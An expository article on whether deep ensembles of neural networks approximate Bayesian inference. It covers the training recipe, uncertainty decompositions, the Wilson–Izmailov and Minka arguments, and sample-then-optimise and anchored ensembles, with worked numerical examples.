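# Deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference, and what they cost

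## What a deep ensemble is and what Bayesian inference over weights requires

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one architecture but start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. Its prediction is the average of theirs. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside a network, often millions of them, and training changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network. Its confidence is also usually closer to how often it is right, whereas a single network tends to be overconfident.

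Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for reasoning about unknown quantities, also leads to an average over networks. It treats the weights as uncertain and averages the predictions from every possible setting of them, counting each in proportion to its probability given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of practical size. A deep ensemble looks like a crude approximation that uses perhaps five networks instead of infinitely many, and researchers disagree about how close the approximation is. The answer affects whether an ensemble is worth using, since one with M networks (its members) needs roughly M times the computing resources of a single network.

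### The recipe

Neural-network ensembles are much older than the name. In the 1990s Hansen and Salamon averaged networks that had started from different initial weights, and Krogh and colleagues varied the training data instead, a history that Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, summarise. The aim then was mostly accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned the same device into a method for estimating uncertainty. Later work generally cites the paper by its 2017 conference date. Its procedure is short:

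1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Draw M independent sets of random starting weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the whole dataset, with the examples in its own random order and no communication between members.
4. To predict, average the M distributions with equal weight.

A scoring rule is a way to grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. If S(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the truth is q, then S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only where p = q. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets this condition, so the first step changes nothing for a classifier.

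Regression, the prediction of a number, does need a change. A standard regression network outputs one value and trains on squared error, which carries no information about spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises large predicted variances, and the second penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. A simpler method is to train several networks on squared error and estimate uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. In the paper's test on predicting the release years of songs, this method's 80% intervals contained about 20% of the outcomes.

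The original recipe also included adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It helped on some datasets, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged it not strictly necessary. Later definitions, such as the one in Jain and Bates (2025), *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, leave it out. On ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, the average log-score penalty fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with the default five, but only to 0.789 with ten.

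### Why every member sees all the data

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, and it helps more if each member is good. The classic way to make members differ is the bootstrap, also called bagging, in which each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original N. A given example gets into the sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, so for large N each member trains on only about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and the remaining draws are duplicates.

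That loss can be worth accepting for a model whose training always ends at the same solution, because otherwise the members would be identical. A neural network's training loss has many local optima, so random starting weights and shuffled data are enough to lead members to different solutions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse and dropped it. Lee and colleagues had measured how much bagging reduced the accuracy of image classifiers, using four members on the CIFAR datasets of small images and five on ImageNet. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

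| Dataset and network | One network | Random starts, all data | Bootstrap samples, same start | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 77.06 | 80.72 | 78.40 | 78.95 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.19 | 66.51 | 62.11 | 61.73 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.79 | 59.94 | 57.46 | 57.39 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.90 | 64.08 | 55.02 | 60.51 |

The last column differs from the second only in the resampling, and it is lower in every row. In the bottom row, the bagged ensemble without random starts did worse than a single network. To find out whether the duplicates or the missing examples caused the drop, Lee and colleagues trained again on CIFAR-10 with 31,500 distinct examples, 63% of the original set, and no duplicates. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the missing examples were the main cause. Nine years later, *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian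 Deep Ensembles* (2024) also reported that bagged ensembles did worse in all its experiments.

This left a gap in the theory, because the bootstrap had been the textbook justification for ensembles, as Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) point out in *Deep Ensembles*, and the version that worked best did not use it. Jain and Bates partly fill this gap. They use a bootstrap that reweights examples at random without omitting any, and they split the resulting uncertainty into a part due to the data sample and a part due to the random seed of training. Over a range of classification tasks, the seed accounted for most of the uncertainty, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured that part. They also prove that the bootstrap estimate converges to the Bayesian one, but under assumptions that include a single correct setting of the weights. Networks violate that assumption, since swapping two hidden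 units changes the weights but not the function, so the support for networks comes from the experiments.

### The posterior and the integral

Write θ for all the weights together and D for the training data. The Bayesian starts from a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the observed labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

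$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe this as an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

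Ordinary training uses only the numerator of Bayes' rule, p(D | θ) p(θ). Minimising the usual loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, is the same as maximising this numerator with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The weights that maximise it are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the point of highest posterior density. In practice, training reaches a mode, which is a local peak of the posterior. The starting weights that lead to a given mode form its basin.

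The top line is easy to compute for any one θ, with one pass through the data, but the integrals are hard. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is a quadratic function of the weights, so the integrals have exact solutions. A network's nonlinear layers make the log posterior non-quadratic, so those solutions no longer apply. Numerical integration fails too, because networks have so many weights. A grid with ten values for each of only 1,000 weights would require evaluating 10^1000 networks. Integrating only around the highest peak is also inadequate, because a network's posterior is high-dimensional and highly non-convex (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*), with many separate regions that may matter.

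What remains is sampling. If one could draw S weight settings from the posterior, the predictive integral would be close to their plain average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s\sim p(\theta\mid D).$$

The deep ensemble's prediction has the same form, with M in place of S. Its members are the weights at which training ends after each random start, and they count equally, whereas posterior samples are drawn in proportion to their posterior probability.

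### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes themselves. More examples of the same kind will not remove it, so high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to measure something new. Epistemic uncertainty is limited knowledge of the right model, which more examples can reduce, so when it is high there is reason to collect more data of the same kind. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the distinction depends on the model and its inputs, so the same variation can count as either kind.

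An ensemble yields an estimate of each. In regression the variance of the averaged forecast splits exactly in two:

$$\sigma_*^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},\qquad \mu_*=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mu_m.$$

Suppose three members predict 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, each with variance 0.04. The ensemble's mean is 1.4. Its variance is the average member variance, 0.04, plus the variance of the three predictions, (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.107. The total is 0.147, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.38, compared with 0.2 for each member. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the members' disagreement. The exact mixture of three Gaussians is awkward to handle, so the 2017 recipe replaces it with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

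For classification the usual measure is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Writing p̄ for the averaged prediction and pₘ for member m's,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

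In the original Bayesian version, the members are draws from the posterior, and I is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the true weights. In an ensemble, I is only the remainder, which measures how much the members disagree.

Suppose two ensemble members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, with a mean of 0.509, and the remaining 0.102 nats is disagreement. If both members had predicted 0.7, the average and its entropy would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, so disagreement cannot be computed from the averaged forecast alone.

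This split is the most widely used one, but it has critics. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, who showed that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance and changes when all the predictions shift together. In the example, moving the two members from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the disagreement term from 0.102 to 0.082 even though the gap between them stays at 0.4, so mutual information is a poor measure of the distance between members. Jain and Bates consider it reasonable for the term to change with such shifts. For two classes and small disagreements, the term is roughly the variance of the predictions divided by 2p(1 − p), so a given spread counts for more when the true answer is nearly certain, which is when there is more to learn.

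### The rival approximations

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, optimised to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. This doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues trained such a network with ordinary gradient methods.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on at prediction time and average the predictions from several random passes through a single network, a method called MC dropout. They show that dropout training amounts to variational inference in a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process.

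The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian on a single MAP solution, and the more sharply the loss curves there, the narrower the Gaussian. MacKay studied it at length for neural networks in 1992, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) places it between variational inference and sampling. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) stresses that it works on a network that has already finished training. The full curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so practical versions simplify it or treat only the last layer.

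Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The basic form proposes a small move and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of posterior densities, so the intractable denominator cancels. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients over the full dataset to propose longer moves that are seldom rejected, and researchers treat it as the reference for accuracy. Stochastic-gradient MCMC methods such as SGLD and SGHMC use small batches of data and added noise, so they need much less computation but are somewhat biased.

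### The scores

Accuracy is the share of right answers and ignores confidence. Negative log-likelihood is minus the log of the probability given to the true answer, averaged over test cases. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If the first class is the true one in the example above, the members score 0.105 and 0.693, a mean of 0.399, while their averaged forecast scores 0.357. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged forecast never scores worse than the members' mean score, whether or not the members are related to a posterior. An improvement on this score is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is Bayesian.

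The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Like negative log-likelihood, it is a proper scoring rule. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right, computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence. If 70 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct, that bin is off by 0.1. The result depends on the choice of bins, and a forecaster who always predicts the base rates can score perfectly while being of no use, so calibration error should be used alongside another score.

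Many tests also measure these scores under distribution shift, where the test inputs differ systematically from the training data, for instance through blur or a change of source. Other tests check whether uncertainty is higher on inputs from outside the training classes. They use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input from outside those classes gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen input from within them, so 0.5 is chance. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the number of independently trained networks needed to match its score.

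### A non-Bayesian alternative

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that by these scores their ensembles matched or beat MC dropout on most tests, but they did not present the result as a success for approximate Bayesian inference. They argued that Bayesian model averaging and ensembling serve different purposes. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages over settings only because the correct one is uncertain, so the posterior concentrates as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps weighting its members equally, and the combination can represent a forecast that no single member could, which helps when none of the available networks is correct. They called the method a "simple and scalable non-Bayesian solution" and hoped it would draw more attention to alternatives to Bayesian neural networks.

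## Arguments over whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov rejected the label "non-Bayesian" in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), arguing that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian model average, and often a better one than methods called Bayesian. Their 2021 essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, answers nine objections. In their view, every practical method falls short of the Bayesian ideal, so methods should be compared by how closely they approximate it. Many researchers had taken early benchmarks, in which ensembles beat variational inference, as evidence against Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argue that if the ensemble is the closer approximation, the same result supports Bayesian methods.

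### The case for the Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov estimate that computing budgets usually limit researchers to evaluating about 10 to 100 settings of the weights. Because an accurate prediction does not require an accurate picture of the whole posterior, the problem is to pick a few settings whose average prediction is close to the full integral.

Those settings should come from regions that hold a lot of posterior mass, which is density multiplied by volume. In a space with millions of dimensions, a wide region can have so much more volume than a narrow one that it dominates the integral, even if the narrow region has a higher peak. Wilson and Izmailov argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to finish in wide basins, which would place the trained networks in regions of high mass. This claim is about how training behaves and does not follow from Bayes'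 rule.

The settings should also compute different functions, because a second network that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average. Retraining from new random weights usually leads to a different basin and a different function, whereas draws from a Gaussian fitted to one basin mostly compute similar functions. The 2020 paper makes this point but also favors wide, flat regions for the variety of good solutions inside them. Both can be true if functions vary somewhat within a basin and much more between basins. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) caution in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so the distance between their weights can overstate their diversity.

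The last premise is that the members can be weighted equally. Training from different starting points reaches very similar losses, and Wilson and Izmailov expect the posterior to have a similar shape around each solution, so each should get about the same weight.

### Members as points for numerical integration

Wilson and Izmailov prefer to describe this as numerical integration, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over chosen points. The points need not be random samples. For example, if x has a standard normal distribution, the average of x² is exactly 1. The points −1 and 1, each with weight one half, give this average exactly, as they do for every polynomial in x up to degree three. An estimate of the average of x² from two random draws would have a standard error of 1.

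On this reading, it does not matter that ensemble members are not posterior samples. The essay also argues that exact samples would be a poor choice when only a handful of points are used, because some might land on low-density settings or duplicate one another. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate the idea on a one-dimensional regression problem, using long sampling runs to get a near-exact answer. The ensemble's prediction quickly approached that answer as they added networks, while extra samples from a mean-field variational posterior made almost no difference.

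The points −1 and 1 work in numerical integration because they are calculated from the normal distribution, and the same calculation gives the error. Treating an ensemble as numerical integration explains why a few varied networks could be enough, but it doesn't bound the error of their average, because the networks come from training rather than from such a calculation.

### Members as point masses

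A second reading keeps the usual sampling formula and changes the posterior. It replaces the true posterior with M equal point masses, each of which puts all its probability on one trained network. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions this needs in regression:

1. Given x, the outcome is Gaussian, and the network supplies its mean and variance.
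2. The prior on the weights is Gaussian, centred on zero, with variance 1/λ.
3. Each member minimises the negative log-likelihood plus ½λ‖θ‖², so it ends at a local MAP solution.
4. The approximate posterior q is the average of point masses, written δ, at those solutions.

Putting q into the predictive integral turns the integral into a sum:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(\theta-\hat\theta_m)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N\big(y;\,\mu_m(x),\sigma_m^2(x)\big).$$

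The original recipe uses this mixture, with the same mean and variance, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained without a prior and mentioned MAP estimation only as a possible extension. A larger reservation is that the final substitution works for any M weight settings, including badly trained ones, so the derivation identifies the approximation without showing that it is a good one. Hoffmann and Elster themselves call the approximation crude.

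Variational inference normally judges q by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, but this is infinite for a point mass. For a Gaussian with variance γ in each of p weights, the divergence from the prior contains the term −(p/2) log(γλ), which grows without limit as γ shrinks to zero and the Gaussian narrows to a point mass. Variational inference therefore cannot select a point mass, since any Gaussian of positive width has a smaller divergence from the posterior.

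Hoffmann and Elster avoid the problem by never minimising the divergence for the point masses. Ordinary training fixes the centres. They then replace each point mass with a Gaussian around the same centre and choose only its variance by the variational criterion. If only the last layer's weights are random, and the centres lie far apart compared with the widths, the answer has a closed form:

$$\gamma_m=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_m(x_i)\|^2/\sigma_m^2(x_i)+k\lambda}.$$

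Here h_m(x_i) is the vector of k values that member m passes to its last layer for training input x_i. With no data, the formula gives the prior variance, 1/λ. As data accumulate, the sum normally grows and the width shrinks towards zero. The variational justification therefore applies to the widened ensemble, and to the ordinary one only in the limit of unlimited data.

### Model averaging and model combination

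Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took their objection to the Bayesian label from a short note by Minka (2002), *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. The note describes a classification problem with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle alone is one hypothesis about the class. An equal vote of the three circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging gets worse with more data, because it assumes that exactly one circle produced all the labels and shifts its weight to the one that fits best.

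Minka notes that this happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%. If each hypothesis allows for wrong labels with probability 0.2, each additional error divides its likelihood by 4. Ten extra errors in 100,000 examples therefore make the odds against the less accurate hypothesis 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of circles, which makes the average converge to the equal vote.

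Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's argument but deny that it applies to deep ensembles. Some ensemble methods enlarge the set of available hypotheses, but a deep ensemble maximises the same posterior several times, so its members should collapse onto a single solution as the posterior does. MC dropout, which many authors call Bayesian, does not collapse in this way. Wilson and Izmailov add that collapse does little harm in a large network, which can probably represent the combined rule by itself.

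The reply is persuasive about the limit of unlimited data, provided that training from every starting point ends at the same function. With limited data, the ensemble still partly combines its members. For example, if three members had each learned one of Minka's circles, their predictions would still get equal weight.

### Equal weights

A Bayesian average weights each mode by its posterior mass, whereas an ensemble gives every member a weight of 1/M. Similar losses and shapes among the modes are a weak argument for equal weights, because small differences in either can greatly change the mass. The posterior depends on the total loss over all examples. If two solutions differ by only 0.001 nats per example, the gap over 50,000 examples is 50 nats, and the better solution has e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the posterior density. A basin that is 0.01% wider in each of a million directions has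 about e¹⁰⁰ times the volume, which would more than reverse that advantage. The correct weights could therefore be far from equal in either direction.

Wilson and Izmailov also say that, from the viewpoint of numerical integration, the demand for unequal weights is "absurd". That is too strong, because the standard three-point rule for a normal distribution puts a weight of 2/3 on the centre and 1/6 on each outer point. Equal weights may still be a sensible choice when nobody knows the right ones. Hoffmann and Elster leave relaxing the equal weights to future work.

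### Adding members does not lead to the posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin object that ordinary ensembles do not provably converge to the posterior "under any meaningful limit". A sampler such as SGLD adds noise that keeps the weights moving through the posterior. Ensemble training has no such noise term, so each member settles near a peak of the posterior. Adding members reproduces the distribution of where training ends, with each basin weighted by how often random starts lead to it.

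Suppose a posterior has two modes with masses 0.9 and 0.1, and that networks in the first give an event probability 0.8 while networks in the second give it 0.2. The posterior predictive probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If training from random starts reaches the two modes equally often, the ensemble's prediction approaches 0.5, not 0.74, as members are added.

Wilson and Izmailov concede that deep ensembles do not converge to the posterior as members are added, but reply that this standard would disqualify nearly every other method. The Laplace approximation and Gaussian variational inference do not converge to the posterior with more samples either. Full-batch MCMC does in principle, but in practice nobody runs it on a network for long enough to benefit, and the stochastic versions, which take less compute, can be biased. Defenders of variational inference can answer that its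 family of distributions could in principle be made flexible enough to contain the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov respond that users almost always choose a Gaussian. Their defence shows that critics apply the standard unevenly, but not that the standard is wrong. D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy is to add a term that pushes members apart during training, which lets them prove convergence as the number of members goes to infinity.

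### Peaks and the spread around them

In high dimensions, very little of a distribution's probability mass can lie near its point of highest density. The density of a standard normal distribution in a million dimensions is greatest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie within a few units of 1,000 away from it. Posterior samples would therefore practically never land near a MAP solution. Wilson and Izmailov describe trained networks as "typical points" at the centres of large basins, but these centres are not typical of posterior samples.

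The effect of replacing a posterior peak with a point mass at its centre depends on how the network's output varies with the weights near the peak. If the output were linear in the weights there, deviations in opposite directions would cancel, and the average output would equal the output at the centre. The point mass would still miss the variation around that average because it has no width.

Hoffmann and Elster measured the effect. They trained ten networks on 200 simulated examples from a known curve with added noise. The ordinary ensemble's 95% intervals for the curve contained it at fewer than 60% of test points. The widened intervals contained it at every test point, so they were somewhat too wide for a 95% level. With a single network, the ordinary method gives no epistemic uncertainty. For a five-member ensemble trained on 437 examples of aquatic toxicity data, widening raised the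 ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance from 0.030 to 0.088. On song release years, with 463,715 examples, the ratio stayed at 0.024.

In both datasets, the intervals for the noisy outcomes had almost exactly correct coverage with or without the widening. The missing spread therefore matters most when there are few data and when the question is about the underlying function, and tests that score only outcomes can miss it completely.

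Wilson and Izmailov reply that another basin usually adds more than further samples from the same one, and that the local spread can still be added, as in their MultiSWAG method. Some newer evidence supports their priorities. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on many synthetic datasets to predict on new tables of data without retraining. It compares plain ensembles of these networks with samplers that start from each member. The samplers captured some additional uncertainty, but the plain ensemble gave most of the attainable gain for the same amount of computation at prediction time.

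### A posterior with one peak

Suppose a model's only weight is an unknown mean θ with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and four observations with noise variance 1 average 1.0. The exact posterior is normal with mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, so the predictive variance for a new observation is 1.2. The training loss is a parabola with its minimum at 0.8, so every ensemble member converges there from any starting point. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero however many members it has, and its predictive variance is 1.0, all from noise. With no observations, the exact predictive variance would be 2.0 and the ensemble's would still be 1.0.

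The essay agrees that an ensemble is often a silly approximation to a posterior with one mode, but answers that network posteriors have far more modes than anyone will find by retraining. This is reasonable, but it makes the case for ensembles depend on the shape of the posterior. It also weakens the reply to Minka, because in this example the ensemble has collapsed before any data arrive, rather than along with the posterior. Every step of the point-mass derivation still holds, so it cannot be used to tell a case where the ensemble works from one where it fails.

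The critics' alternatives also have problems in this example. The ensemble's members are identical, so they add no new hypotheses, and "model combination" is no better a description of it. The Laplace approximation is exact here because the posterior is Gaussian, but when a posterior has many modes, it puts all its probability around one of them. Its accuracy in the Gaussian case is therefore little evidence that it works well for neural networks.

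However, D'Angelo and Fortuin point out that ordinary training has no constraint that makes ensemble members differ, so diversity is not guaranteed in networks. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), which applies ensembles to fluid simulation, calls them approximate Bayesian inference but names achieving diversity among members as their main difficulty.

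### Three different questions

Recent papers still describe the method in conflicting ways. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) states without argument that independently trained MAP solutions approximate the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their 2026 review that the method lacks the formal variational or sampling justification of traditional Bayesian methods, although they credit later work with linking it more rigorously to variational inference. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) studies El Niño prediction with ensembles of 100 networks. It calls the ensemble a discrete approximation of a Bayesian model average, but also "not Bayesian in the classical sense" because it does not converge to the posterior. Jain and Bates offer their frequentist account as a complement to the Bayesian one.

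These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because their writers use "Bayesian" to answer different questions. One question is whether the method was derived from Bayes' rule, and the published record shows that it was not. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built it from proper scoring rules and repeated training, and Wilson and Izmailov accept that the original motivation was not Bayesian. Hoffmann and Elster later showed that it can be written in Bayesian form.

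Both sides agree that a deep ensemble generally does not converge to the posterior as members are added. They disagree about whether a method should have to converge to be called Bayesian, since popular methods that are widely called Bayesian do not converge either.

Whether an ensemble's predictions are close to the posterior predictive is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the network, prior and dataset. Wide basins, varied functions and similar masses are reasons to expect the predictions to be close, but each has to be checked in the trained networks. Good test scores cannot replace a comparison with the posterior. The 2021 essay notes that an ensemble can generalise better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data come from a slightly different distribution from the training data, in which case a closer approximation would score worse.

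## Linear and infinitely wide networks, where the match can be calculated

An ensemble's predictions and the posterior predictive both have exact formulas for models that are linear in their weights and for neural networks with infinitely wide hidden layers trained on squared error, so the match between them can be calculated. The linear case shows what has to vary between members for them to be posterior samples, and the infinitely wide case shows that an ordinary deep ensemble has only part of that variation.

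### One weight and one observation

One example is the model y = θx + noise, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on θ, noise variance 1, and a single observation, y = 2 at x = 1. The prior is centred on 0, and the observation alone gives an estimate of 2. Both have variance 1, so they get equal weight and the posterior mean is 1. Their precisions (inverse variances) add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the posterior variance is 0.5.

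An ordinary ensemble has no spread here, as with the earlier single-peaked posterior. Every member ends at 2 without a penalty, or at 1 with the penalty that matches the prior.

The missing variance comes back if each member gets a slightly different problem to solve. Give each one its own noisy copy of the target, ỹ = 2 + ε, where ε has the same variance as the observation noise. Also give each one its own draw θ̃ from the prior, and penalise the distance from that draw instead of the distance from zero:

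$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;(\tilde y-\theta)^2+(\theta-\tilde\theta)^2=\frac{\tilde y+\tilde\theta}{2}.$$

A member with ỹ = 2.6 and θ̃ = −0.4 ends at (2.6 − 0.4)/2 = 1.1. Across members, the mean is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The solutions are normally distributed with the same mean and variance as the posterior, so each one is an exact draw from it. The noise in the target and the draw from the prior each contribute 0.25 to the variance, so an ensemble with only one of them would have half the correct variance.

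### The general result for linear models

The same trick works with any number of weights. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, y the vector of targets, σ² the noise variance and 1/λ the prior variance of each weight. Each member draws ỹ from N(y, σ²I) and θ̃ from N(0, I/λ), and solves

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|\tilde y-X\theta\|^2+\lambda\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2=H^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top\tilde y}{\sigma^2}+\lambda\tilde\theta\Big),\qquad H=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\lambda I.$$

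The posterior of a linear model has mean H⁻¹Xᵀy/σ² and covariance H⁻¹. The solutions have the same mean because θ̃ averages to zero. The two random terms in the bracket have covariances XᵀX/σ² and λI, which add up to H. Multiplying H by H⁻¹ on both sides gives H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹, the posterior covariance.

The name "sample-then-optimise" comes from a paper on the noiseless case that Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the noisy version as a lemma. Antorán's thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), shows that the method is equivalent to Matheron's rule, a geostatistics technique that had already appeared in a 1978 book. Matheron's rule turns a function drawn from the prior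 into one drawn from the posterior by adding a correction that depends on how far the function is from the data.

This method is attractive in practice because it avoids storing H, which has 10¹² entries for a million weights. Each sample requires solving one optimisation problem of the kind that deep-learning software already handles.

### Plain training is enough when there is no noise

Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and is given one noise-free observation, y = 2 at x = (1, 0). The observation fixes the first weight at 2 and provides no information about the second, so the second weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

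Each ensemble member starts gradient descent from a random draw from the prior and minimizes the loss (2 − θ₁)², with no penalty and no added noise, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. The gradient moves θ₁ to 2 and is always zero for θ₂, which stays at its random starting value. Each trained member is therefore an exact posterior sample, so the ensemble performs exact Bayesian inference in this model. At a new input (1, 3), the members' predictions have mean 2 and variance 9, the same as under the posterior.

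*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) summarises what Matthews and colleagues proved and gives the conditions: a linear model with more weights than it needs to fit the data, no noise, starting weights drawn from the prior, and gradient descent run to convergence. Each condition matters:

- **Noise.** With noisy data, the first weight should keep some variance, but plain training removes all of it, as in the one-weight example.
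- **Penalty.** Ordinary weight decay pulls the unused weight to zero in every member. It is the penalty that matches the prior when the aim is a MAP solution, yet here it destroys the uncertainty that the prior is supposed to supply.
- **Prior.** Plain gradient descent gives the right answer in general only if all weights have the same prior variance and are uncorrelated. Suppose the observation is y = 2 at x = (1, 1) and the prior variances are 1 and 4. The posterior means are 0.4 and 1.6, because the weight with the looser prior takes up more of the change. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so the members average 1 and 1.
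- **Convergence.** If training stops when it has closed 90% of the gap in the first weight, that weight has mean 1.8 and variance 0.01 instead of 2 and 0.

The condition on the prior turns out to be the one that fails for infinitely wide networks.

### Anchored ensembles

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, apply part of this to real networks. Each of the M members draws its own "anchor" weights from the prior and trains with a penalty on the distance from that anchor. For regression with noise variance σ² and prior variance 1/λ, member j minimises

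$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f(x_i,\theta_j)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda}{N}\,\|\theta_j-\tilde\theta_j\|^2 .$$

The targets get no added noise, so the members in the one-weight example end at (2 + θ̃)/2, which has the correct mean of 1 but a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Pearce and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian priors and likelihoods, the mean is right and the variance of each weight is usually too small. For two weights, they also prove that the correlation is usually too strong. They show that a wider distribution of anchors, with variance 2 in the example, would correct the error exactly. For a network, however, the right width depends on how tightly the data constrain every combination of weights, which nobody can compute at scale. The practical method therefore draws anchors from the prior despite this bias.

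The size of the bias follows from their formula. If the data reduce the variance along some direction in weight space to a fraction v of its prior value, the anchored ensemble reduces it to v² of that value instead. The method is exact when the data leave the direction untouched (v = 1) or fix it completely (v = 0). The relative error is largest for directions that the data constrain well but not perfectly. If the one-weight model has 100 observations at x = 1 instead of one, v is 1/101, and the anchored variance is about a hundredth of the posterior variance.

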